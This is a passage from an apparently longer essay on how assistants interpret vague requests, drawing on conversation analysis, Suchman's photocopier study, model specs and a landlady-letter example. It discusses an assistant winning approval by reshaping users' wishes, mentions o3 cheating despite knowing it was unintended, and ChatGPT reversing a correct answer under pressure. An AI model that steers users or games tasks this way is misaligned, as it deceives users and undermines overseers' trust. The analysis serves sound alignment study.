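The user in the draft example can have an intention before the assistant replies but decide some of what "clean this up" should cover only when they see an edited letter. Researchers who study conversation have found that people often settle what they meant this way, with help from the person they are talking to. If users do the same with assistants, premise 2 of the recoverability argument is too simple, because part of the intention a model is supposed to serve doesn't exist until the model has replied.

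### What a reply shows about the request

When someone asks "How are you?" and hears "Fine", the answer also shows that the other person heard a question, thought the speaker had finished, and judged that the occasion called for one word rather than a long story. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, observes that each turn in a conversation can show how the speaker understood what came before. People mostly show this while trying to do something else, such as answer, agree or refuse.

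The first speaker can then correct a misreading. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a press officer at a Civil Defense headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She tells him that she means the roads, and he says "Oh!" and begins again. Schegloff calls this *third position repair*, because the request comes first, the reply that reveals the misreading second and the correction third.

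Most misunderstandings are caught earlier. In another recording, Marcia explains to her ex-husband why their son is flying home instead of driving. She says that the top was "ripped off" his car, notices that this could mean torn, and adds that somebody helped themselves. Her ex-husband checks by saying "Stolen," and she confirms it. Annie's kind of correction is the last chance that conversation regularly provides to fix a misunderstanding, after the speaker has left the words uncorrected and the hearer has seen nothing to query.

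Schegloff uses these cases to argue against an old idea in sociology, that people understand one another because a common culture has put the same contents into their minds. He follows Harold Garfinkel, who found that people explain even very simple sentences differently when asked. On Schegloff's view, people understand one another because they have routine ways of finding and fixing the differences that matter. An assistant therefore doesn't have to start with the user's assumptions, as long as its replies show what it has assumed and it can use the user's corrections.

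Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, go further and argue that it takes two people to ask a question. In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Clark and Brennan say that when Alan first uttered the words, he hadn't yet managed to ask her anything. A contribution has a *presentation* phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an *acceptance* phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The two people need to understand each other only well enough "for current purposes", and Clark and Brennan call the process of reaching that understanding *grounding*.

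They also argue that people want positive evidence of understanding, not just an absence of complaints. Nods, murmurs and continued attention provide some, but in a typed exchange the evidence comes mostly from whether the next turn fits. If the assistant replies with the edited letter, the user can see in every line how it interpreted "clean up". If it instead edits the file itself and reports "All cleaned up!", the user has to open the file and compare versions to find out.

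### Meaning more than one had decided

Annie had meant the roads all along, so there was a definite intention to recover. Other exchanges are harder to describe. Chad is standing in a hallway, holding his small son's hand, and asks Debbie whether she will be free from 1:30 to 2:30. She thinks so, and asks, "You want me to watch him?" Chad says, "Yeah."

His first question may have been a request already, or he may have been finding out whether a request was worth making. *The interactional achievement of speaker meaning* uses the example to propose that what a speaker means is what the two people end up treating as meant. The paper traces a chain of inferences, all of them about the first utterance:

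$$A_{\text{priv}}(t_0)\rightarrow A_{\text{pub}}(t_1)\rightarrow B_{\text{priv}}(t_1)\rightarrow B_{\text{pub}}(t_2)\rightarrow A_{\text{priv}}(t_2)\rightarrow A_{\text{pub}}(t_3)$$

Here *A* is Chad and *B* is Debbie. Chad privately expects Debbie to take his question in a particular way, and his words make certain readings publicly available. Debbie privately settles on one reading and shows it by her reply. Chad privately compares her reading with his expectation, then shows whether he accepts it. Onlookers can observe only the public steps.

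At the last step, Chad can correct Debbie, confirm that she was right, or change his mind about what he was asking and accept her interpretation. The last two look the same to an observer. People may accept an interpretation because it is close enough to what they meant, because it suits them better, or because a correction seems too trivial or embarrassing to make.

The linguist Michael Haugh, whose examples the paper borrows, thinks that hints exist partly to exploit this. In one example, Sirl and his house guest, Michael, arrive outside the bathroom together, and Sirl asks when Michael is leaving. Michael asks if he is in a hurry. Sirl says he isn't, but he doesn't move. Two seconds later, Michael offers him the bathroom and he accepts. Sirl gets what he presumably wanted without asking for it, so nobody can accuse him of being pushy.

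The psychologist Herbert Clark calls the result of such an exchange a *joint construal*, and his book *Using Language* treats meaning itself as joint. In *Joint Meaning*, Carassa and Colombetti (2009) argue that this view conflates two things. They imagine a boss, Barry, who hopes to take his employee Evelyn to dinner and asks whether she is free tonight. She says yes and suggests that they use the evening to work on their project draft. "Oh, well ... yeah," says Barry, and they agree to meet at the office at half past eight.

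Carassa and Colombetti point out that Barry's intention when he asked the question is a fact about Barry that nothing Evelyn says afterwards can alter. But Barry and Evelyn do settle something between them, which Carassa and Colombetti call *joint meaning* and define as a joint commitment to the effect that the speaker has performed a particular communicative act. This commitment creates obligations, so if Evelyn changes her mind at seven o'clock, she ought to ring Barry and give a reason, whatever he was hoping for at the start.

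When the hearer is an assistant, it helps to distinguish what the user meant by a request from what the user then agreed to. The two may differ, and a theory that includes only the agreement can't describe what happened to the original intention.

### "Clean this up" over four turns

Suppose the draft is a letter to the user's landlady about a broken boiler, and the user sends it with the usual message. They want the spelling corrected and would be annoyed to get the letter back in Spanish, but they haven't thought about much else.

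The assistant corrects the letter's spelling. It also changes "You have ignored me for three weeks" to "I haven't heard from you in three weeks" and points this out.

The user now reads the letter properly for the first time since writing it. They ask the assistant to restore the original sentence, because she *has* ignored them. They also ask it to cut the fourth paragraph, about a deposit she was slow to return two years ago, because they notice it looks petty now that the spelling mistakes no longer distract from it.

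The assistant does both and leaves the rest alone. The user reads the new version and decides to send it.

The user wanted the spelling corrected from the beginning. They hadn't thought about the sentence, but they would probably have objected to softening it if asked, so the assistant's mistake revealed a preference they already had. They made the decision about the deposit during the exchange. If asked beforehand whether to keep that paragraph, they might well have said yes, since they had taken the trouble to write it.

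The user might still say afterwards, "That's what I meant by cleaning it up." This is a good statement of what the assistant should now do, but a doubtful report of what the user had in mind when typing the request. Premise 2 is therefore true of the spelling, true in a weaker sense of the sentence, and false of the paragraph. A test that marks only a model's first reply to a single message could not assess how the model handles the paragraph.

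The *ThoughtTrace* study includes a real request that took shape during the conversation, when a user who was close to a solution remembered another problem.

An assistant need not ask about everything first. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the *joint* effort of being understood, and often start with something rough because the other person can help to finish it. In one exchange they quote, a speaker gets as far as "That tree has, uh, uh", the listener supplies "tentworms", and both are satisfied. A vague request can be sensible for the same reason. Answering five questions about tone and length might be more work for the user than responding to one edited version, and seeing the letter would have helped more with the deposit paragraph than any question. Asking first makes more sense when the result is hard to undo. A user can quickly reject an edited letter, but may not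 be able to recover files that an assistant deleted from their desktop.

The user's acceptance is also weak evidence of a correct reading unless the user could easily have noticed a mistake and objected. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant is 70% sure it has read a request correctly, and that users accept a correct reading 95% of the time. If they also accept a misreading 60% of the time, because complaining is a nuisance, acceptance raises the probability of a correct reading only to 79%. If they accept a misreading just 10% of the time, the probability rises to 96%.

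### A photocopier that followed a plan

The best-known study of a machine that could not take part in this kind of repair is Lucy Suchman's 1985 report, *Plans and Situated Actions*. Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, analysed videotapes of first-time users working with a photocopier that had an "expert help system".

The system's first questions were about the job, such as whether the original was bound and whether the copies should be two-sided. It treated the answers as a statement of the user's intent, selected a matching plan, and displayed the plan's instructions one step at a time. Its sensors registered only a few changes in the copier, such as someone raising the document handler, closing a cover or pressing a button, and it had no camera or microphone.

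To decide what to display, the program started from the end of the plan and worked backwards. It checked whether printing was complete. If not, it checked the requirements for printing, such as a closed cover and a raised handler. When it found one that the copier's state didn't meet, it displayed the instruction for that step.

Suchman divided her transcripts into four columns: what the users did and said that the machine could not detect, the few actions that it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reasons for displaying it. When two people try to copy a journal, the first column shows them reading aloud, struggling with a latch and wondering what a "registration guide" is. The second shows that they raised the handler, closed the cover and pressed Start.

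This was sometimes enough. The same pair found that their original was larger than standard paper and decided to copy it again at a reduced size. With the journal still on the glass and the cover closed, the program skipped the instructions they had already followed and displayed the one to press Start. It appeared to be tracking their progress, although it could not detect whether there was a document on the glass.

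The same method failed on a later attempt. Two-sided copying needed loose pages, so users with a bound document first had to make an unbound master copy and then copy that. The pair had made their master, but the pages of their two-sided copies came out in the wrong order, so they started the second stage again. They didn't change their description of the job because they were still trying to get two-sided copies of a bound journal, so the machine displayed the instructions for copying a bound document.

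The users expected the machine to move on. One thought it would continue "after it realizes that we've done all that". After eight seconds of silence they began to doubt this. They went back to the job description, left it unchanged and got the same instructions. Then one of them opened and closed the part of the machine for bound documents, hoping it would register that they had finished. Finally they realized that what they were now copying was no longer bound, and that they should tell the machine so.

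Their original statement of intent still described the job as a whole, but not what they were doing at that moment. Suchman argues that this will keep happening to any system that treats a stated goal and an assumed plan as sufficient context, because every goal belongs to larger ones and contains smaller ones. She compares a plan to a map. A traveller can use a map that leaves out most of the landscape because they can also look at the landscape, whereas the copier had only its plan. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes her later explanation that the system "had such a limited access to what people were actually doing".

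Some of this criticism no longer applies. The pair solved their problem by talking, and an assistant can now take such talk as input. If a user types "We've already made the master copy", a language model can drop the earlier steps without being programmed to. It can also refer to the earlier part of the conversation, whereas the copier kept no history.

Her criticism still applies to whatever the user does between messages. The user may have rung the landlady, rewritten the letter in another program, or read only the first line of the assistant's reply. When they paste the letter in again and write "Clean this up", they may want the assistant to undo the damage from its last attempt, but the message looks like a new job. The problem is worse when an assistant carries out a long task by itself, since it may work for an hour on a request that stopped matching what the user wants after ten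 minutes. The user can correct it only if they realise that it is still following the old plan, and the people at the copier took some time to realise this.

### Who does the repairing

An assistant that can take corrections may still rely on the user to notice when one is needed. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) tried to provoke misunderstandings in ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and looked at whether the user or the model dealt with them.

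In one test, the user wrote that they had dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke. ChatGPT offered sympathy about the violin without asking what had broken. Pütz and Esposito then went back and tried several different follow-up messages.

When the user said they hadn't meant the violin and that the bottle had broken, ChatGPT apologised and described the accident correctly. When they said only that "the other thing" had broken and left them with pieces of glass, it apologised again but described someone dropping a bottle. When they mentioned the broken glass without pointing out a mistake, it switched to advice about broken glass and didn't acknowledge that it had been talking about a violin.

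In another test, the user said Mandy was taller than Bill and then asked about "Mandi". ChatGPT treated Mandy and Mandi as the same person. When the user said Zara was taller than Bill and asked about "Sara", ChatGPT replied that it had no information about Sara. Either change in spelling could have been a typing error or a trick, and a person might have asked which. ChatGPT picked one reading each time without mentioning the other.

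The last test shows that an apology needn't mean a repair has worked. When asked whether 9791 is prime, ChatGPT said no, on the grounds that 97 × 101 is 9797, a different number. When the user asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and correctly said that 9791 was prime. When the user asked whether it was sure now, it apologised again and went back to the wrong answer, though neither question had given it any information about the number.

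Pütz and Esposito conclude that the system took part in repair without grasping what the repair was about, and that its successes were accidental. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication never requires two parties to share a thought. Each interprets what the other produces in its own way, so a machine can be a competent partner without understanding anything, as long as people find its replies informative. Users do the understanding, and Pütz and Esposito propose teaching them to do it well.

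"Accidental" is too strong a word for the violin example, because the advice about broken glass was suitable in every version and the one clear error was about which object had fallen. The tests are also few and the model is very old, so they can't show how often current assistants fail to ask. They do show what to look for in a reply to a correction. A good conversational partner remembers the rejected reading and uses the correction to work out where it went wrong, while a poor one just writes a new reply to the latest wording. The two can look alike when the correction contains the whole answer.

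The difference matters in the third turn of the draft example. The user who says "No, I meant the spelling" is asking the assistant to correct the spelling, but also implies that it should undo its other changes. An assistant that responds only to the words will check the spelling of its own rewrite.

Users don't always treat a reply as something to answer. *Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026) analyses videos of people using ChatGPT and finds that they switch between treating it as a conversational partner and treating it as a document that stays fixed while they work. Someone who copies two sentences out of the edited letter and closes the window is treating it as a document. They have neither accepted the assistant's reading nor repaired it, and anyone looking at the record would have trouble telling which parts they wanted.

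### The robot and the coffee mug

In Schegloff's examples, the person whose words caused the trouble tries to fix it. People can also decide that a strange reply isn't worth pursuing. In *Domesticating robots, domesticating language*, Buono (2026) describes a case from a Japanese robotics laboratory where he began fieldwork in 2023.

A doctoral student, Akahori, had connected a wheeled service robot to GPT-4, which turned spoken requests into plans. The robot had already learned which objects were likely to be in each part of a room laid out as a small home, with Styrofoam partitions separating the kitchen, bath and other areas. When Akahori asked it to find some candies, the robot drove to a basket of them in the kitchen and said it would bring them. When someone asked for snacks, it went to a bowl of fruit, which delighted the students.

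Then Akahori asked, "Could you grab a coffee mug?" The robot stayed where it was and replied, "Why don't you pick it yourself?"

Everyone laughed. Akahori rebooted the system and carried on testing, and it never happened again. He told Buono that some noise must have made the robot hallucinate. Another lab member called it the sort of error you get when you put a robot in a messy world. At the next meeting, someone told it as a funny story before the discussion of results.

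Buono thinks the laboratory's members dismissed the reply about the mug too quickly. It was good English and made sense as an answer, and he wonders whether the people were standing closer to the mug than the robot was. The laboratory had been celebrating the robot's "openness", but Buono argues that its members welcomed surprises only in how the robot carried out a request. Fruit was a charming answer to "snacks" because the robot was still doing what it was asked. The reply about the mug raised the question of whether a request should lead to obedience at all, and they classed it as noise.

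Buono calls the engineers' attitude *hylomorphic*, after Aristotle's doctrine that a thing consists of matter and the form that organises it. In his account, they treated the robot's words as raw matter and supplied the form themselves by deciding beforehand what would count as a useful reply. They called this alignment. An assistant professor told Buono that a response must not only make sense but also fit the task people are using the robot for. Buono objects that meaning then never emerges from the exchange, and he extends the objection to Grice and to any view on which intentions come before interaction. He is agnostic about whether language models make the kind of creative inference his reading describes, and he doesn't claim that the robot meant what it said.

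A plainer explanation is that a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce an unusual reply once and not again. "Why don't you get it yourself?" is a common retort in the films and stories that such models are trained on. The robot also had no arms and only announced its actions, so it could not have picked up a mug, although Buono doesn't report whether GPT-4 had that information. One reply that nobody could reproduce is very little evidence of anything, and a student with a prototype to test had good reason to move on.

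But calling the reply "noise" expresses the engineers' decision to ignore it and doesn't explain what caused it. They could have found out more by saving the exact text that GPT-4 received and running it a hundred times, with the people recorded as standing near the mug in half the runs. If the retort came up mainly when the people were near the mug, it was a response to the situation and Buono was right to ask about it. If it came up once or twice regardless of where they stood, Akahori's guess was roughly correct. The engineers could also have answered the robot with "Can't you reach it?", which would have been an ordinary third turn, but rebooting the system removed the chance.

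Buono's case is less damaging to intent alignment than he suggests. Before the robot spoke, Akahori already wanted a mug fetched, or at least wanted to see whether the robot would try. A person who gets that retort from a friend may have to reconsider the request, because the friend's time is worth as much as theirs. To say that a robot's reply should have the same effect, one has to argue that the robot has some claim of its own, and Buono's agnosticism leaves him without that argument. An assistant can still have good reason to question a request. For example, if the landlady has already replied to the letter, the user will be glad to know before asking for another draft.

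### Satisfying users by changing what they want

The main objection to treating intentions as something people settle in conversation is that an assistant that helps form a user's intention can satisfy the user by shaping what they want. This can happen without any planning by the assistant, as long as developers train models on users' approval and some replies win approval by changing the standard users judge them by.

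Suppose the assistant could respond to the letter in two ways, and that the user would score each of them out of ten.

| Reply | By the user's standards before the exchange | By their standards afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the spelling and nothing else | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrites the letter and warns that the original sounds aggressive | 5 | 9 |

Training that rewards the user's approval at the end of the exchange favours the rewritten letter whether or not the original sounded aggressive, because the warning raises the score as long as the user believes it. Over many conversations, a model could learn to give such warnings readily, and its users would report that it understands them well.

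Judging replies by what the user wanted beforehand is the obvious remedy, but it would also penalise the assistant for being useful. A user who asks only for a spelling check will be glad to be told that their letter admits to something that could lose them their home. In the four turns described earlier, the user's decision to cut the paragraph about the deposit was an improvement by their own standards, but it would count as a mistake if judged by their earlier wishes. Neither the earlier standard nor the later one is reliable by itself, because the score doesn't reflect how the user's wishes changed.

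Joint accounts of meaning are especially open to this objection. The linguist Chi-Hé Elder proposes that when communication goes slightly wrong, the meaning both people accept should take precedence over what the speaker intended, and that the hearer's response can override that intention. She expects this to count as successful communication as long as the hearer's reading is compatible with the speaker's larger goal. That condition works well enough between equals such as Debbie and Chad, because Debbie has no interest in making Chad want a babysitter. But an assistant that is allowed to override what the user meant, and that also influences the user's larger goal, could meet the condition by changing the goal.

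People can help someone influence them by supplying a meaning for what that person says. *Plans and Situated Actions* describes an experiment by Garfinkel in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room. The answers were random, but the students found advice in them. When one answer contradicted another, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose, and they reinterpreted the earlier answers to fit. One student asked about coming to school every night to study, got a "no", and took it as the counsellor's opinion that he shouldn't.

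Nobody was trying to manipulate these students, and the answers contained no advice. If people can fit their own problems around random answers, a user's feeling that a fluent assistant has grasped what they wanted all along is poor evidence that it has. Suchman similarly thought that the intelligence in conversations with DOCTOR, an early program that imitated a therapist, came from the people interpreting it.

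Defenders of a negotiated account can reply that people influence one another's wishes all the time. Evelyn turned a dinner invitation into an evening's work, perhaps deliberately, and few would say she wronged Barry. A good editor talks writers out of things. An assistant that avoided all influence would have to return the letter without comment, and even that would leave the user more confident in the letter than they should be. But Barry noticed the change and could have said he had been thinking of dinner. A writer knows the editor has opinions and can compare them with somebody else's. One model may also nudge millions of letters in the same direction, which no editor does.

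A negotiated account therefore needs a way to tell whether the user changed their mind on their own or the assistant steered them. It first needs a record of what the user wanted beforehand, which is why Carassa and Colombetti's distinction is worth keeping. If "what the user meant" is only whatever they finally accepted, steering can never count as a failure. For a letter, the record can be as simple as the original draft and a list of changes. When more is at stake, an assistant could ask the user what they want before showing them its own version.

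The assistant should also influence the user only through reasons the user can check. If it says "This sentence admits that you withheld the rent", the user can reread the sentence and see whether that is true. "This may come across badly" is harder to check, and could more easily sway anyone who is nervous about a letter. The user should still be willing to accept the change if they knew exactly what led the assistant to suggest it. Askell and Carlsmith apply a similar standard to dependence on Claude, which they accept in forms that the person would endorse on reflection, though this standard is weaker if the person reflects with Claude's help.

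Developers must provide the remaining safeguard, because users can't see how a model learned its habits. If training rewards only approval at the end of a conversation, the assistant may give reasons that are true but that it learned to give because they won approval. Developers could ask some users a week later whether they were glad they sent the letter, or show them both versions without saying which the assistant wrote. They could also check whether a model's suggestions push users with very different drafts towards the same letter. A user who asked for a spelling check and ended up with a gentler letter may have learned something about their tone, but if nearly everyone ends up with a gentler letter, including users whose landladies had ignored them for three weeks, the preference for gentleness probably came from the model.

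## Standards that do not rest on the user's private intention

A developer who can't fully trust a user's earlier or later wishes might look for a standard that doesn't depend on the user's private intentions. Such a standard could also settle questions the user never considered, such as what to do about the fourth paragraph of the letter to the landlady.

### What a reasonable reader would understand

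In 1952, a Virginian named Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife agreed to sell their farm to a man named Lucy for $50,000. Both Zehmers signed it. Zehmer later said that he had been drinking and was only joking, but the state's highest court upheld the sale because Lucy had good reason to think the offer was serious. Under what lawyers call the objective theory of contract, a person's words bind them to what a reasonable person in the other party's position would take the words to mean.

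When this standard is adapted to assistants, users have asked for whatever a reasonable reader would take them to be asking for, given the message and everything else the assistant knows about the situation. In the draft example, such a reader would correct the spelling and punctuation, fix a sentence that didn't make sense, and return a finished letter, but wouldn't cut the paragraph about the deposit. Reasonable readers might disagree about whether to soften "You have ignored me for three weeks", and in that case the standard gives no single answer.

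Suppose the user works in a law firm, where a "clean" copy of a document is one without tracked changes, and that is all they wanted. An assistant that corrected the spelling would have misunderstood what the user intended, but because its reading of the message was reasonable, the objective theory holds that it did what the user asked.

That verdict suits contracts better than assistants. Courts hold people to the public meaning of their words partly to protect those who rely on them, as Lucy did when he began arranging the money for the farm. An assistant has nothing comparable to lose if the user says, "No, I just meant the tracked changes." Its first reply may be excusable by this standard, but that is no reason to hold the user to the public meaning of the request. The standard applies more naturally to the landlady, who may act on what the letter says.

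Courts also take into account private intentions that the other party could detect. In an English case of 1939, a firm offered hare skins by the pound at the price it had meant to charge per skin, which was about a third of what it intended. The buyer accepted, but the judge refused to enforce the bargain because the buyer must have realised that the price was a mistake. Similarly, an assistant that already knows how the user's office uses "clean" can't justify a different reading by appealing to what most people mean by the word.

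Defenders of intention will say that the reasonable reader is also looking for an intention. A reader who didn't ask what the user was probably trying to get would have only the dictionary senses of "clean up" and no way to choose between them. If they are right, Grice's account of how hearers interpret speakers also describes the reasonable reader, and the standard still depends on an intention, namely the one the reader attributes to the user.

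This reply is correct, but an attributed intention is easier to work with than a private one. A reader can reasonably attribute an intention to a user who never formed it. If the user had no view about the semicolon in the third line, a reader still meets the standard by taking them to want obvious faults corrected. The standard therefore doesn't need premise 2 of the recoverability argument, that the user has a definite intention beforehand. Premise 4 also matters less, because a public meaning is by definition something a reader can get from the message and what they know of the situation.

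The defender can still ask why anyone should care what a reasonable reader would attribute to the user. Presumably we care because such readers are usually right. If their interpretations stopped matching what people wanted, users would have little reason to want an assistant that interpreted requests the same way.

### What a user can be held to

Another way to avoid private intentions is to ask what a speaker has committed themselves to. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, discusses the linguist Bart Geurts's view that to perform a speech act is to undertake a social commitment. Geurts's opponents are *intentionalists*, who think it is to act with a communicative intention. For Geurts, a commitment relates two people and a proposition:

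$$C_{a,b}\,p$$

This means that speaker *a* is committed to hearer *b* to act on *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Barney telling Betty, "I'll feed the cat." It is then common ground between them that Barney has committed to feeding it. If the cat goes hungry, Betty can complain, and it won't help Barney to say that he never intended to feed it.

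It is less obvious what a request commits someone to. One way to apply the idea is to ask what the user could fairly deny having asked for. The user cannot fairly protest "I never asked you to change anything" if the assistant corrects the spelling, but can if it cuts the deposit paragraph. The user could also fairly deny having asked the assistant to email the letter to the landlady, since the request said "before *I* send it". This makes commitment a useful standard for assistants that can act, because it limits them to what the user has openly asked for.

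A standard based on what users commit themselves to doesn't remove intention entirely. An actor who promises on stage to feed a cat hasn't committed to feeding one, and a user whose toddler presses "send" has requested nothing. To explain why, we have to mention what these people were or weren't trying to do. Working out what someone has committed to also requires the reasonable-reader standard, since people are committed to what others may fairly take them to have said.

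However, Geurts's account requires less mindreading than Grice's. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, welcome it because it addresses the puzzle of how young children can communicate if doing so takes as much mindreading as Grice's account demands. The puzzle may be easier to solve if a speaker only has to do something that others can hold them to. For the same reason, an assistant could keep track of what a user has committed to without representing several layers of the user's thoughts.

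The standard is weak because users owe an assistant very little. Barney should apologise to Betty if he changes his mind about the cat, but a user who asked for a spelling check and now wants the whole letter rewritten can simply ask. Commitment helps determine what an assistant may do without further permission, but it is little help in judging which permitted edits would be good.

### What a good assistant would do

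A standard for good edits could come from the assistant's role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should meet the norms appropriate to that role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant rather than with the user's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe training on human feedback as learning to approximate a standard, such as harmlessness, from people's judgements. They deny that it recovers a "true reward function" in somebody's head. Their description fits InstructGPT rather well. Its labellers never met the users, so it is doubtful that they could judge what the users intended, but they could still be good judges of what a helpful reply looks like. A developer who accepts this description should stop calling the result alignment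 with user intent.

Norms vary with the kind of conversation as well as the role. If an event in the draft happens on 31 November, a good assistant would query the date in a complaint about a boiler, but in a ghost story the writer may have wanted a day that doesn't exist. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, uses pragmatics to set out ideals for conversational agents in scientific discussion, democratic politics and creative storytelling. They call their survey of these norms impressionistic and say that putting them into practice needs more work.

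For the letter to the landlady, the role of editor calls for correcting errors, keeping the writer's voice and listing any changes the writer might miss. It probably also calls for mentioning a sentence that could lead to the writer losing their home. Because an editor's standards stay the same when the user's change, they help with the problem of assistants that win approval by changing what users want. A needlessly gentle rewrite with an exaggerated warning about the original is poor work by those standards, even if the user is delighted with it.

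This standard still depends on the user's intention in two ways. First, an assistant has to know whether the user means to write a letter or a ghost story before it knows which norms apply. Second, one of an assistant's main duties is to find out what the user wants. An editor who followed every convention but never considered what the writer was trying to do would be a bad editor. The assistant's role is most useful for things the user hasn't thought about, because it provides a default.

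### How OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to read requests

The main developers use all of these standards, though they describe their aim in terms of intent. OpenAI published a new version of its *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026, with guidance now based on five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, avoid harm, be honest and open, support people in making their own choices, and take care over its work and those it affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation.

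*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as asking GPT to grasp what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. This leaves out part of OpenAI's position. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that reads instructions only literally will fail in cases its users didn't anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the user's judgement with the model's own.

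In an OpenAI example close to the draft example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise this and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. So if the letter to the landlady is furious, GPT may say so, but it shouldn't quietly return a calm one. Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, GPT should cover the possible readings if it can and seek clarification as needed.

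The new version also has a section on context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises. GPT should distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred about them. It shouldn't treat a one-time request as a permanent preference unless the user says so, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, GPT should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically should check before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

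OpenAI treats some unstated wishes differently from others. In the 2025 version, it gave the example of a user who implicitly permits the model to swear by asking it to talk like a realistic pirate. In the new version, hints can still override weak defaults like the one against swearing. But Newsroom America reports that GPT should argue from a particular perspective only when someone explicitly asks it to, not because the user seems to want to hear that perspective. If a user asks whether their landlady has behaved badly, GPT shouldn't take their side just because it has correctly inferred that they want it to.

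Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. Askell and Carlsmith give an example of reading a request too literally, in which a user asks for a word that means "happy" and gets only one, when they may have wanted several. A user who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but needn't fix them. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants. In its work, Claude should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position.

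One of Anthropic's tests gives almost no weight to the individual user's intention. Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best way to respond to all of them. The test is mainly for requests that could lead to harm. A chemistry student with an innocent question may get a guarded answer because other people who send the same message might use a fuller answer to cause harm.

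The rules in the two documents correspond to the standards roughly as follows:

| Developer | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Find the most plausible interpretation, neither too literal nor too liberal | Public meaning |
| OpenAI | Cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request | Public meaning, where readers would differ |
| OpenAI | Never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction | Commitment |
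| OpenAI | Don't treat a single request as a permanent preference | Commitment |
| OpenAI | Stay objective unless someone asks for a particular perspective | Role, which an explicit request can override |
| Anthropic | Do what an exemplary professional would do | Role |
| OpenAI | Raise what the user may regret, but leave the decision to them | Reflection, limited by commitment |

Only the last row has the developer consider what the user might come to think, beyond what the user has communicated. In that case, the model may comment but may not take action.

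OpenAI has also changed how it classifies mistakes. The 2025 version listed the assistant that deletes the files on a user's desktop under "misaligned goals". Mowshowitz reports that the new version replaces this category and "execution errors" with a single one for failures that originate with GPT. OpenAI therefore no longer lists misunderstanding as a misaligned goal, which brings it closer to Christiano's view that an honest misreading isn't misalignment. Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep distinguishing between having the wrong goal and carrying out the right one badly.

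Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have answers supported by several considerations at once, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details are an example, since almost anyone would check. A harder case would be a user who told the assistant last month that they regretted an angry letter to their sister, and who now pastes in an angry letter to their landlady and writes "clean this up". Under the rules, GPT should leave the anger in and may mention the tone, but the rules don't specify whether it should mention the sister. That might be the most useful thing it could say, or the user might find it intrusive.

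Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Whether alignment needs language

All three standards assume that people tell an assistant what they want in words. LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that this is unavoidable because robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. LaCroix treats an artificial system's "values" as its objective function, the quantity the system works to maximise, and relates the alignment problem to principal-agent problems, which arise when one person acts for another but has different aims or knows things the other doesn't. For example, a builder may know better than the homeowner what is behind the plaster.

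LaCroix argues that no amount of rewarding a system or letting it watch people will make it robustly aligned unless people can also talk to it. The argument is plausible because a signal agreed in advance covers only situations somebody foresaw. A homeowner and a builder could agree that one knock means "stop" and two mean "carry on", but they would have no knock for "keep the old tiles, because my mother chose them". Language lets people say things they have never needed to say before, including why they want something.

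There are apparent counterexamples to the claim that robust alignment requires language. A guide dog serves its owner reliably with no more than a few commands, though its task is narrow and its trainers prepared it for most of what it will meet. A nurse can look after a patient who speaks no language the nurse knows, though the two have a great deal in common, including similar bodies and similar pains. Two systems could also have matching objectives by luck, without exchanging a word. LaCroix could answer that luck isn't robust, since nothing would restore the match if circumstances changed. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends heavily on what "robust" means. If robust alignment *means* alignment that people can restore by explaining what went wrong, it is unsurprising that it requires language.

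These doubts still allow a weaker claim, that language is by far the best way we have to tell a general assistant what matters, given that it will meet situations nobody planned for. But the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised about inferring wants from behaviour also applies to language, because speaking is behaviour and an observer needs assumptions to interpret it.

LaCroix's thesis would be bad news for alignment if models had no access to meaning, as Bender and Koller argued of systems trained only on text. If current models can interpret requests as well as the evidence suggests, the thesis is mildly encouraging, because they meet a condition that a system trained only on rewards doesn't. But meeting that condition doesn't guarantee alignment. In METR's example, o3 could say that its cheating wasn't what the user intended, which shows that a system can understand an instruction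 and still not follow it.

### Unusual speakers and new situations

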